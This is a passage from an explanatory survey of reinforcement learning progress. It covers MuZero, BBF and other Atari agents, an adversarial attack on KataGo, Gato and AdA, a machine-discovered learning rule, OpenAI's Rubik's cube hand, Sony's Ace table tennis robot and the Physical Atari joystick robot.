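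In Go, MuZero slightly outperformed AlphaZero. Its learned model still worked well when it searched for ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training. On 57 Atari games it reached a median human-normalised score of 20.4. Planning during play mattered less in Atari than in Go, and MuZero did well even with a single simulation per move. Planning was more important during training. When the researchers replaced planning-based training with Q-learning in Ms. Pac-Man, the program learned more slowly and ended up much weaker.

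MuZero learned to plan without consulting a simulator, but it still relied on the game's rules. The real game determined which moves were legal in the current position and who had won, and all of MuZero's practice took place in a simulator that applied the rules perfectly.

### Thousands of years of practice

The AlphaZero game counts below come from *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). The board-game figures in the third column are for a hypothetical person who plays ten games a day.

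| Program | Practice | Time for a person |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, each Atari game | 200 million frames | 38 days without a break |
| MuZero, each Atari game | 20 billion frames | 10.6 years without a break |
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | 4.9 million games | 1,300 years |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version | 29 million games | 7,900 years |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million games | 6,600 years |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games | 12,000 years |

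Even these figures leave out the 800 simulations that AlphaZero's search ran for every move of its training games. The programs also ended up much stronger than any person, so the table doesn't show how much practice they needed to reach human level, though no human champion has played close to a million games.

MuZero did not need all of this practice. A version that searched stored games again with its latest network reached a median score of 7.3 on Atari from 200 million frames per game, the same number that DQN had used.

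### Human-level Atari in two hours

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) narrowed the gap much further. Its program, BBF, played each of 26 Atari games for 100,000 four-frame steps, or 111 minutes, about as long as the human tester had practised.

BBF is a descendant of DQN that learns more from each step. DQN updated its network once every four steps, while BBF makes eight updates per step, or 32 times as many. Training this heavily on little experience tends to make a network fit its earliest experience too closely. BBF therefore resets its network at regular intervals, returning the last layers to random values and moving the earlier layers halfway toward random values, and then relearns from its stored experience. Much of what it learned came from also predicting its own internal description of future screens, and it did substantially worse without this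 extra task. A larger network helped too, but only in combination with the other changes. When the researchers enlarged an earlier program's network without those changes, its performance collapsed.

BBF's headline score was 1.045, slightly above the human level of 1. This is an interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all runs and discards the highest and lowest quarters. The results for individual games vary enormously:

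| Game | Random play | Human tester | BBF | BBF's human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 370.6 | 12.8 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 16.7 | 1.06 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 6,951.6 | 2,008.3 | 0.26 |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 40.5 | 0.00 |

BBF beat the tester in 12 of the 26 games. Its median score across games was 0.917, below human level, but very high scores in games like Breakout raised its ordinary mean to 2.247. EfficientZero, an earlier program that plans with a learned model, had a slightly lower interquartile mean than BBF, at 1.020, but beat the tester in 14 games. "Human-level" is a fair description of the middle of BBF's results, but BBF played Breakout brilliantly and made no progress in Private Eye, which would seem strange in a human expert.

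The benchmark also leaves out 29 harder games from the full collection of 55. Schwarzer and colleagues tested BBF on all 55, with a 25% chance at each step that the console would repeat the previous action instead of the one BBF chose. The repeated actions made little difference, but BBF's average was lower over all 55 games than over the benchmark's 26. On both the 26 benchmark games and the other 29, BBF roughly matched DQN, which had trained on 500 times as much data.

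Two hours of play also means different things for a program and a person. BBF took about ten hours on half of a powerful graphics processor to learn from its 111 minutes of play, and the simulated game was paused while it did so, which isn't possible for a human player or a robot with a real joystick. But the human tester had spent years learning to see and knew what a ball or a ladder was before playing. BBF started each game with a random network, so comparing practice times alone puts it at somewhat of a disadvantage.

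Researchers are still building on BBF. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) considers whether combining several value estimates could prevent the efficiency loss that comes from simply enlarging a network.

### What the games supplied

Games have several advantages for these programs that most real-world tasks lack. The rules are exact, so a simulator can be perfect. The score is clear, so nobody has to judge the result. Programs can also play many games quickly, and losing does no harm. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips to play its 44 million chess games in nine hours, or about 1,360 a second.

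AlphaZero started with no knowledge of strategy, but DeepMind's engineers did supply some knowledge of the games. They gave it a network whose structure matches the grid of the board, and they adjusted its exploration to the typical number of legal moves in each game. This is far less knowledge than older chess programs contained in their thousands of handcrafted rules.

AlphaZero is a general learning method, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, as it did for DQN and MuZero. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on RL and games, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. In their announcement *AlphaZero* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues acknowledged that AI systems could master specific skills but often failed at even slightly modified tasks.

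### Beating a superhuman player by playing badly

Superhuman programs can fail even at the game they were trained on. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used RL to train an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a leading Go program that learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

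The opponent did not play Go well. Its best-known trick is to let KataGo surround a small group of stones with a large ring, and then to surround the ring. KataGo does not respond until it is too late to save the ring. Human experts can learn the trick and consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. The attack also worked on other Go programs that the opponent had not trained against, and the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist such attacks.

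KataGo probably misses the threat because strong players rarely steer a game into such positions, so self-play provides little practice in them. Millions of games made it superhuman against opponents who try to play well, but did not give it the simple understanding of encirclement that lets a person spot the threat. The attack is also a success for RL, since trial and error found a weakness that the experts had missed.

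### One network for many tasks

DeepMind trained a single network, Gato (2022), on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Gato reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 of them. It learned mostly by imitating recordings of other agents, so it is evidence about generality more than about RL. DeepMind left the Atari game Boxing out of the training and then gave Gato some demonstrations of it. Gato's earlier training made it worse at learning the game than a network that started from scratch, an effect called negative transfer.

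AdA, another DeepMind agent, did much better at adapting. It learned by RL on a vast pool of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, where it might have to experiment to find out which objects combine to make the one it needs. Its network no longer changes after training, but it keeps its earlier attempts at a new task in memory and uses them to do better on the next attempt.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compared AdA with people on 30 handmade tasks it had not been trained on. Both improved over repeated trials, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply as people did, especially in the first few trials. In the wider tests, AdA performed better with more trials on over 80% of tasks.

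An agent that practises on enough different tasks can learn how to learn, and then adapt to new ones as quickly as a person, so learning from reward does not have to produce a program as narrow as AlphaZero. But the agent needed a long period of slow learning first, and the new tasks took place in the same kind of simulated world as the old ones. This is weaker evidence of generality than learning an unrelated game would be.

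### A learning rule found by machine

In all these programs, people had designed the rule by which the agent learned. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Nature, 2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues used a machine to find the rule. A second network takes in an agent's actions and rewards and sets the targets towards which the agent adjusts its outputs, as the TD formula does in DQN. The researchers trained many agents this way, repeatedly adjusting the second network to increase the agents' reward.

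The resulting rule, Disco57, outperformed the hand-designed ones on the 57 Atari games. *Paper Notes* (2026), a summary of the study, gives its interquartile mean as 13.86. This is not comparable with BBF's 1.045, because BBF had only two hours of play. Disco57 also worked on several other sets of games, including NetHack, a complicated dungeon game. These were a better test, because the search for the rule had used the Atari games. Disco103, a version found using a more varied set of environments, was stronger still.

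The rule also makes the agent learn predictions whose meaning no one chose in advance. Oh and colleagues examined these predictions and found signs of upcoming large rewards and of how undecided the agent would soon be about its actions. A standard value function does not single out either one.

The discovery supports RL, since reward guided both the agents and the search for their learning rule. But it weakens the case for copying the rule that neuroscientists think they have found in dopamine cells, because a rule that wasn't taken from any animal worked better. The discovery also depended even more than the earlier programs did on simulation that takes little compute, since testing each candidate rule required training agents with it.

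## Two robots trained in simulation: the Rubik's cube hand and the table tennis player

Unlike a game-playing program, a physical robot can practise only in real time. Its parts wear out, and a random movement may break something. Many roboticists therefore train a policy in a simulator and then run it on a physical robot, which they call simulation-to-real transfer. Practice in a simulator is fast and harmless, as it is in games, but the simulated physics is never quite right. Real rubber may grip better than simulated rubber, or a real motor may respond a few milliseconds later, and a policy trained only in the simulator may depend on these inaccurate details.

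Two robots made this approach famous. In 2019 OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, showed a robot hand that could manipulate a Rubik's cube until it was solved. In 2026 Sony's robot Ace beat professional table tennis players.

### Making reality one more variation

Engineers usually compensate for an inaccurate simulator with domain randomisation. They train the policy in many simulated worlds that differ slightly in friction, masses, delays and lighting. If the policy works in all of them, it may also work in the real world, because the real world may differ from the simulated ones no more than they differ from each other.

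Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, show how much this matters. One of OpenAI's networks had to work out from camera images which way the cube was facing. The researchers trained it entirely on computer-generated pictures, with and without random variation, and then tested it on real ones:

| Training pictures | Average error in simulation | Average error on the real robot |
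|---|---|---|
| Varied | 6.5° | 7.8° |
| Not varied | 4.0° | 128.8° |

Without variation, the network did better in simulation but was useless in reality. A random guess would be wrong by about 126° on average.

The difficulty is choosing how much to vary. With too little variation the policy fails on the robot, and with too much it struggles to learn at all. OpenAI had previously set the ranges by hand. For the cube, it developed automatic domain randomisation (ADR), which works like this:

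1. Training starts in a single simulated world, based on measurements of the real robot. Every property, such as the size of the cube, has a lower and an upper limit, which are equal at first.
2. The program picks one property and sets it to one of its limits. It draws the other properties at random from their current ranges and records how well the policy does.
3. After enough attempts, the program moves that limit outwards if the average result is good, and inwards if it is bad.
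4. Meanwhile, the policy keeps training in worlds drawn from the current ranges.

By the end of training, the simulated cube's width varied from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres and its weight from 36 to 158 grams. Gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with 9.8 on Earth.

Policies also learned faster when the ranges widened gradually than when they were wide from the start, and wider starting ranges slowed learning more. Akkaya and colleagues suspect that starting with wide ranges would make a hard enough task impossible to learn, because rewards would be too rare.

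They tested ADR on a simpler task, in which the hand had to turn a block to one requested position after another, up to 50 times in a row. The first two policies below had the same network and trained for the same time, just under 14 days:

| How the ranges were set | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically | 40.5 | 13.3 |
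| Automatically, with much more training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

Each policy had only ten trials on the real hand, so these averages are rough, but a fivefold difference between policies that did about equally well in simulation is hard to attribute to chance. Manually set ranges had worked better the year before, when OpenAI tuned them to its robot at the time. A policy from that year averaged 18.8 successes when it was new and 4.0 when the researchers ran it again in 2019, presumably because they had changed both the robot and the simulation.

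### Forty-three steps without dropping the cube

The hand has five fingers and sits in a cage with three cameras and a motion-capture system that tracks its fingertips. About 12 times a second, the policy chooses a small movement for each of 20 joints. In training, the policy received a reward for getting closer to its current goal, 5 more for reaching it, and a penalty of 20 for dropping the cube.

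Each goal was either to turn the top face by 90 degrees or to flip the whole cube so that another face was on top. A conventional program, Kociemba's solver, computed which turns would solve the puzzle, and the hand was trained with RL to carry them out.

OpenAI trained the policy with an actor–critic method, using the same code it had used for a program that plays the video game Dota 2. The critic received the exact state of the simulation, including details that no sensor on the real robot could provide. This was possible because only the actor has to run on the robot. Over several months the policy gained roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines with 32 processor cores each.

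For most tests, the researchers used a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angle of each face by Bluetooth. The cameras supplied only the cube's position and orientation. In a harder version, the cameras also supplied the face angles, and the only change to the cube was a small cut in each centre sticker.

To save labour, the researchers started each test with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is just as hard as the reverse. The full sequence took 43 steps, made up of 26 quarter-turns and 17 flips. A test ended early if the hand dropped the cube or spent more than 128 seconds on one step. Each policy had ten attempts:

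| Policy | Source of face angles | Average steps | Reached 22 steps | Reached all 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, two weeks | Sensors in cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, two weeks | Sensors in cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, several months | Sensors in cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| ADR, several months | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The hand handled the cube quite reliably despite its low success rate on full scrambles. If every step were equally hard, a 20% chance of completing 43 steps would mean the hand succeeded at about 96% of individual steps. To complete the sequence 90% of the time, it would need to succeed at almost 99.8% of steps, failing about once in 400. The full test was also harder than a typical puzzle, because most scrambled cubes can be solved in fewer than 26 quarter-turns.

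How much of the improvement came from ADR is less clear than the table suggests. Akkaya and colleagues measure the breadth of the variation by averaging the logarithms of the widths of all the ranges:

H = (1/d) Σ log(upper limitᵢ − lower limitᵢ)

where d is the number of properties. H rose from −0.084 in the two-week ADR policy to 0.479 in the best one, which means that a typical range was about 76% wider. But the best policy also trained for much longer and with about four times the computing power.

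The researchers also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket and poked it with a toy giraffe. The hand could still make several turns and flips in each case, though they didn't measure how much worse it did.

### The argument over "solving"

OpenAI's 2019 announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand*, opened by saying that the company had trained a pair of neural networks to solve the cube. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued for combining neural networks with explicit rules, called this misleading. In his Gradient essay *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation*, he complained that many readers thought the system had learned which faces to turn, when an algorithm from 1992 had worked that out. He also pointed to the sensors in the cube and the 20% success rate. *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI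 Community* (Wiltz, 2019) reports that Marcus called the work itself impressive and suggested the title "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning".

OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, complained of "bad faith criticism". In the company's defence, its announcement had named Kociemba's algorithm, given both success rates and listed the cube with built-in sensors. Its robotics head, Wojciech Zaremba, replied that OpenAI also had weaker results without the sensors. When Marcus said that the success rate on fully scrambled cubes without sensors was zero, Zaremba answered, "Not true Gary." The figure in OpenAI's paper is zero, but it comes from only ten attempts. A hand that succeeded one time in ten would fail ten times in a row about a third of the time, so Zaremba may have known of successes outside the test.

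Marcus was right about the presentation. The Washington Post had to correct its story, and even Wiltz's article about the dispute said that OpenAI had taught an AI "the rules and methods of solving a cube". But working out the turns, which the hand didn't learn, was the easy part. The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed* argues that holding and moving an object without dropping it is much more impressive. A purpose-built machine at MIT had already solved a cube in 0.38 seconds.

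OpenAI trained separate policies even for the block and the cube, so The Next Web was wrong to suggest that the hand could just as easily have juggled tomatoes. Marcus asked whether such a system could open bottles, and how much retraining that would take. OpenAI had presented the project as a foundation for general-purpose robots, but it did not report results that would answer either question.

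In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) counts the system as a hybrid of deep RL and a symbolic algorithm, the solver. The solver divided a long task into steps that each took a few seconds and ended in a reward. Credit assignment would have been much harder if the only reward had come when the whole cube was solved. The result therefore shows that RL can learn difficult handling, but gives little evidence about whether it could also have learned to plan the 43 steps.

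### What the hand learns while it works

The weights of the hand's network do not change after training, but the network has a memory that it updates as it acts. AdA, the DeepMind agent that adapted to new tasks within a few attempts, has one too. Akkaya and colleagues tested the effect of the hand's memory in 10,000 simulated trials. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later ones took about 4. When the researchers wiped the memory partway through, the next flip was slower, and then the times fell again. When they disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then gradually declined, though the hand never did quite as well as with all its joints working.

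They also trained a small separate network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were no better than chance at the start of a trial, but after the hand had handled the cube for a while they were right more than 80% of the time, even though nobody had trained the policy to record the cube's size.

So the hand does learn during use, but only about the object and the hand's own condition, not how to do a new task. It may not retain what it learns for long. The real hand seemed more likely to drop the cube after getting stuck on a turn, and the researchers suspect that by then it had "forgotten" how the cube behaves in a flip.

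### A robot that sees spin

A table tennis robot has much less time to correct errors. The ball can travel faster than 20 metres a second and spin more than 160 times a second, according to Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*. Spin changes how the ball curves and bounces, so a robot that sees only the ball's position will often misjudge where it is going.

Ace has nine cameras around the table that each take 200 pictures a second. It compares their views to find the ball's 3D position to within millimetres. Three more units measure spin with event-based sensors, in which each pixel registers only changes in brightness. Because there is no delay between full pictures, these units can measure spin up to 700 times a second. Moving mirrors keep them pointed at the ball.

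Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) reports a total delay of 20.2 milliseconds between the robot's sensing and acting, compared with about 230 for elite players. At 20 metres a second, a ball travels about 40 centimetres in Ace's reaction time and 4.6 metres in a person's. The table is only 2.74 metres long, so a human player often has to start moving before seeing much of the ball's flight, while Ace has time to watch the ball first.

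Sony built the arm for the project. It has two sliding joints and six rotating ones, and the policy can adjust a swing 1,000 times a second. Sony trained the policy with model-free RL, entirely in simulation, using practice shots based on recordings of human play. As with OpenAI's hand, the critic received perfect information while the policy received only realistic sensor readings. The policy learned to combine these readings and predict where the ball would go. Peter Dürr, who led the project, had doubted that this would work on a physical robot.

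Ace learned its strokes through RL, but not its serves. To find serves, a genetic algorithm searched simulated motions for ones that gave the ball high speed and spin, and the team then tested the best on the robot. During play, a separate part of the system picks the type of stroke for each shot, partly to make Ace harder to predict, and the policy carries it out. Ace doesn't plan a match as a person would. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, says that most of the RL is in the physical skills and that tactics and strategy still have room for improvement.

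### From elite players to professionals

Sony's paper in Nature, published in April 2026, covers matches that Ace had played a year earlier. Its "elite" opponents had competed for more than ten years and trained for about 20 hours a week, according to Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players*. The later results come from a press release by Sony AI (2026) and from Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026):

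| Date | Opponents | Ace's results | In the Nature paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Five elite players | Won 3 of 5 matches | Yes |
| April 2025 | Two professionals | Lost both matches but won one game | Yes |
| December 2025 | Two elite players and two professionals | Beat both elite players and one professional | No |
| 17 February to 18 March 2026 (no outside umpires) | Nagao, Shiomi, Okano and Ono | Won every match against Nagao and Okano, 75% and later 100% against Shiomi, and none against Ono | No |
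| 25 March 2026 | Kihara, Igarashi and Ryuzaki | Won 100%, 50% and 33% of matches | No |
| 21 April 2026 | Hirano | Won 100% of matches | No |

In the published matches, Ace won 16 points directly from its serves against the elite players, who together won 8 from theirs. It returned at least 75% of balls spinning up to about 72 times a second, which is less than half the highest spin rates in the sport. It also reacted quickly to balls that clipped the net, which are rare and hard to simulate. According to Nature Asia, the former Olympic player Kinjiro Nakamura had thought one of Ace's shots impossible until he saw it, and now believes people could play it too.

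Sony says that Ace now consistently outperforms professionals, which is a fair description of its results against women. It won every match against Miyuu Kihara, ranked 26th in the world, and Miu Hirano, who once ranked 5th. Its record against men is mixed, and it lost every match to Ono, whose best world ranking is 296th. Hirano estimated that Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men.

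The professionals in the 2026 matches had never faced Ace before. Hirano found it hard to play a machine that had no emotions to read and reset after a mistake. With more practice, players might find a weakness, as the researchers who attacked KataGo did in Go. The little evidence so far doesn't suggest that practice helps, since Ace did better against Shiomi in their second session, almost three weeks after the first. However, Sony was improving the robot throughout this period.

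### Learning between matches

The improvement since April 2025 had many causes. Sony made the policy network about twice as large and the critic about eight times as large. It replaced a collection of policies with a single one that can play nine types of shot, combining three directions with three kinds of spin. An extra reward encouraged the robot to move early to where it would hit the ball. Sony also gave the arm more powerful motors, made the robot over 4 kilograms lighter and cut the delay in detecting the ball from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5. A more efficient search found better serves. Because so much changed at once, nobody can tell from the match results how much of the improvement came from better learning.

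Some of the most important changes came from the matches. The team added human opponents' shots to the simulated practice and used the new measurements to correct the simulator. For example, harder smashes showed that the simulator overestimated air resistance, so a shot that landed on the table in simulation would fly too far in reality.

Sony transferred Ace's policy from the simulator to the robot without further training. Ace adjusts its swing to each ball during a rally, but it improves only when its engineers use recordings of its matches to revise the simulator and then retrain the policy.

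OpenAI and Sony disagree somewhat about how accurate a simulator must be. OpenAI's *Learning dexterity*, on the earlier block-turning project, stressed that its training did not need physically accurate modelling, while Sony considers accurate modelling of the robot essential. The difference is smaller in practice, because Akkaya and colleagues also found that matching the simulated hand more closely to the real one improved performance significantly. The tasks also differ in how much error they allow. A hand that turns a cube slightly too far can turn it back, but a table tennis player that hits the ball slightly too hard loses the point. Randomisation can teach a policy to cope with not knowing exactly how heavy a cube is, but it can't replace precision when there is no time to correct a mistake.

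### How much was learning?

Reinforcement learning did a central part of the work in both robots, but far from all of it:

| Part | Rubik's cube hand | Ace |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward | Finger movements for turns and flips, and how to adjust to a particular cube | Strokes in a rally, and moving into position |
| Learned or found by other methods | Estimating the cube's position from labelled images | Serves, and corrections to the physics models |
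| Hardware and sensing | An existing robot hand with modifications, fingertip tracking, and usually sensors in the cube | A custom-built arm, nine cameras and three spin sensors |
| Simulator | A roughly modelled cube and a more carefully measured hand, with automatic variation | Detailed models of the ball's flight and its contact with table and racket, refined using match data |
| Designed by people | The solver, the two types of goal, the rewards and the limits on motor force | The types of shot, the system for choosing between them and the rewards |

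OpenAI's experiments give some idea of how much the parts other than the learning algorithm mattered. With the algorithm and training time unchanged, automatic randomisation raised the average number of block turns on the real hand from 2.7 to 13.3. With the same policy for moving the fingers, the hand completed about half as many steps with the cube on average when the face angles came from cameras instead of sensors inside the cube.

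Sony has published no comparable breakdown of Ace's wins. Ace's reaction time is such a large advantage that beating a professional doesn't show that it has learned to play as skilfully as one. Stone says that no earlier table tennis robot had hardware or ball tracking as good as Ace's. But even with fast sensors, Ace has to choose a racket angle, and it still can't produce as much spin as the best professionals. Its wins suggest that RL can learn control good enough for professional sport when engineers provide excellent sensors and a good simulator.

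Transferring skills from simulation to a physical robot is an advance on the game-playing programs, which had perfect simulators. But it extends RL only to tasks that people can simulate well. Cubes and balls are fairly simple objects, and a computer can easily check whether a face has turned or a ball has landed on the table. It would be much harder to simulate a kitchen full of wet dishes, soft food and children, or to write a reward for tidying it. A robot that learned on its own hardware would not need a simulator, but it could not get the 13,000 years of practice that the cube hand had in simulation.

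## Physical Atari, a robot that learns while it plays

In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a cheap robot for studying RL on hardware, without a simulator. It plays old Atari games by watching a screen through a camera and moving a joystick. The paper's five authors include Richard Sutton and John Carmack. Carmack wrote the games Doom and Quake and later founded Keen Technologies, the company behind the robot.

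### A reward that a camera can see

The robot, called the Robotroller, holds an ordinary Atari joystick in a 3D-printed frame. One motor moves the stick up and down, another moves it left and right, and a third presses the fire button. A small separate computer runs the game and shows it on a five-inch screen. The builders put the cost at under $1,000.

The agent also needs a reward. Carmack (2025), in *UpperBound 25 talk notes*, describes an earlier version of the robot that got its reward by using a camera to read the score on the screen. Doing this reliably was harder than the team expected and turned out to be the trickiest part of the project. The team had several score readers and still worried that they would fail in public. The team gave up on Yars' Revenge, which hides the score most of the time, and on Berzerk, which moves the score around.

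The 2026 version avoids the problem by showing square black-and-white patterns called AprilTags on the screen next to the game. They look like simple QR codes and are easy for software to read. Four mark the corners of the game. A fifth shows whether the latest reward is 1, 0 or −1, and a sixth changes each time a reward other than 0 arrives, so the agent can count rewards that come in quick succession. This works well, but the agent never has to judge for itself how it is doing.

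The team had to fix the robot several times to make it last. Plastic gears wore out, so the team replaced them with metal ones. Then the joysticks wore out because the motors moved them too jerkily. The team made the movements smoother, but a motor that got stuck could draw so much current that someone had to restart it. The team then added a reflex that makes the motor go limp for a thousandth of a second when the current passes a limit. The agent does not learn this reflex and cannot override it.

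The robot takes about 165 milliseconds to respond to something on the screen, or about ten frames of an Atari game. That covers showing the picture, capturing and processing it, and moving the stick, but not the time the network needs to choose an action. People are no faster, taking about 250 milliseconds on average to react to something they see, according to *At Human Speed* (Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum, 2018).

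### A world that does not wait

Most RL benchmarks are turn-based, like board games. The simulator pauses until the agent chooses an action, carries it out immediately, and pauses again. AlphaZero could search before each move because the board didn't change while it searched. Carmack objects that "Reality is not a turn based game". Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) summarises his talk as an argument that AI research has become too comfortable with such simulations.

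Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, split the reward that an agent loses in a world that keeps moving into three parts:

total loss = loss from learning + loss from inaction + loss from delay

The first part exists in any RL problem, because an agent makes mistakes while it learns. The other two arise because the world keeps changing while the agent chooses an action. Suppose the world changes every 50 milliseconds and the network takes 200 milliseconds to choose an action. If the agent observes, computes and acts in turn, it acts at only one step in four, and the joystick stays where it was for the other three. More training doesn't help, because even a perfectly trained network would miss those three steps.

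As a remedy, Riemer and colleagues propose running four copies of the network, each starting 50 milliseconds after the last, so that one finishes at every step. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another remedy, in which parallel computation lets a network with N layers act N times as often.

But each action still responds to a world that is four steps old. How much this costs depends on how predictable the world is. In the worst case, the loss per action grows in proportion to

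1 − pᵏ

where k is the number of steps that pass while the network is computing, and p is the probability of the likeliest next state at the point where the world is least predictable. If p is 1, the agent can work out where things will be and loses nothing. If p is 0.9 and k is 4, the expression is already 0.34.

The same problem affects language models that play games. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on six types of game, including Snake and Tetris, and scored their progress from 0 to 100. When the games paused for each decision, the large language model GPT-6.1-sol, which takes about 19 seconds to respond, beat a model called Jev, which takes about half a second, in five of the six. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 and Jev averaged 13.51. Speed alone was not enough to play well, since no model averaged more than 16.62. Jev's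 score rose to 24.19 after GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures between games and wrote instructions for it.

### When actions take effect late

According to Carmack, most of the older model-free algorithms cope fairly well with a delay between choosing an action and seeing its effect. Their scores fall quickly in Breakout and more slowly in Ms. Pac-Man. Many of the newer, more efficient algorithms fail because they learn to predict each action's effect and assume the effect is immediate. If the agent chooses "left" just as an earlier "right" reaches the joystick, its model learns that "left" moves the paddle to the right.

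"Fairly well" may overstate how well the older methods do. Firoiu and colleagues trained a model-free agent on six Atari games with delays of up to a third of a second. Longer delays significantly lowered its scores in five of the games, and the results for Ms. Pac-Man were mixed. Its scores fell even though its input included the actions it had chosen that had not yet taken effect.

In principle, that list of pending actions is all the extra information an agent needs. But with 18 possible actions and three pending, each screen can be paired with 18³ = 5,832 different lists, and the number grows exponentially with the delay. It is usually more practical for the agent to use a learned model to predict, from what it sees, what the pending actions will do, and then choose an action for the situation it expects. Firoiu and colleagues compare this with human vision, which seems to place moving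 objects where they will be by the time we notice them.

They tested the idea in Super Smash Bros. Melee, a fast fighting game, against the top player in the UK. An agent with a delay of about 200 milliseconds and no prediction lost all six of its games. One with prediction won three of eight after less than half as much training.

Valensi, Derman and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search-Based Policy Optimization under Stochastic Execution Delay*, did the same for EfficientZero, one of the efficient planning programs Carmack's warning covers. The standard version learned poorly in most of 15 Atari games when actions took effect late. A version that predicted ahead through the pending actions had the best average score in 39 of 45 tests with a fixed delay, and in 42 of 45 with a changing delay. So planning with a learned model can still work despite a delay if its designers allow for it. However,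 this program received the exact delay at every step. A physical robot would have to estimate it, and the Robotroller's delay varies from 123 to 165 milliseconds depending on the movement.

### Perceive, act, then learn

Learning takes time too. In a common RL algorithm, the agent observes the result of its last action, chooses the next one, updates its values, and then acts. Travnik, Mathewson and colleagues (2018), in *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments*, moved the update to after the action. If the environment doesn't change while the agent computes, the order makes no difference to what the agent learns. But in one experiment, a robot arm moved quickly towards an egg and had to stop when a person pressed a button. With the usual order, the arm hit the egg more than four times as often as an arm with a hard-wired stop. With the new order, it did about as well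 as the hard-wired arm.

Physical Atari uses the new order. Its loop runs like this:

1. The camera takes 30 pictures a second. Software finds the corner tags, straightens the image of the game and reads the reward.
2. A network takes in the picture, blended with earlier ones, and a summary of the agent's recent actions. From these it estimates the reward to come. The agent chooses a new action 15 times a second, usually the one with the highest estimate. With a probability of 1 in 64 it picks at random.
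3. The agent sends the action to the motors immediately.
4. After every fourth picture, the agent adjusts its network using 16 examples. Four are its most recent experiences, and the rest are random ones from its stored experience.

In the last step, the agent moves its estimate towards

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ¹¹r₁₂ + γ¹²V

which is the discounted reward over the next 12 pictures, plus the discounted value V of the situation after them. Twelve pictures take 0.4 seconds, so this target reaches past the delay and includes some of the action's actual results. The discount factor γ is 0.99 per picture, which means that a reward ten seconds away counts for only about 5% of an immediate one. That suits games in which points come often, but it would not suit a long household chore with a single reward at the end.

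Running in real time also limits which algorithms the robot can use. BBF could pause its simulated games to learn, but Physical Atari has to finish each update while the game is running. It also learns from only one running game, whereas many agents learn from dozens of simulated games at once. Carmack points out that this makes learning harder because successive experiences are so alike.

### Six games and 145 hours

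Javed and colleagues first tested whether the robot could learn reliably. It played Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo, all with the same learning settings. It did at least four runs of each game, and each run started from scratch and lasted five and a half hours. The runs took about 145 hours in total, and nobody had to step in.

The agent improved at every game, with similar results from run to run. This is good evidence that an RL agent can learn in hours using a camera and a real joystick, without a simulator.

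It is less clear how well the robot played, because the researchers averaged the reward over each whole run, including the first clumsy minutes. In Pong, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each point it wins and −1 for each point it loses. Its average stayed below zero, so it lost more points than it won over the run. In a later 12-hour experiment, however, its hourly average rose above zero.

The tags also simplify the task. In Ms. Pac-Man a dot is worth 10 points and a bonus item can be worth thousands, but the largest reward a tag can show is 1. An agent that maximises this reward may pass up a bonus item to eat a few dots. Clipping rewards in this way is an old technique for keeping learning stable, but it means the agent is not quite maximising the game score.

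Javed and colleagues did not compare the robot with a person learning the same games on the same equipment. Such a comparison would be fairer than most between people and game-playing programs, because both would use the same screen and joystick and react at similar speeds. Each run trained a new network on a single game, so the results can't show whether an agent would remember its first game after moving on to a second.

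### The same policy on another body

The second experiment tested how trained policies perform on another robot. Agents trained on each of the six games for six hours. The researchers then froze the policies and tested them both on the robot and joystick used in training and on a second set built to the same design.

The policies did worse on the second robot in all six games, and the drop was largest in the games where timing mattered most. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. The policy had learned exactly how far and how fast the first robot's joystick moved, and the second robot's joystick was slightly different.

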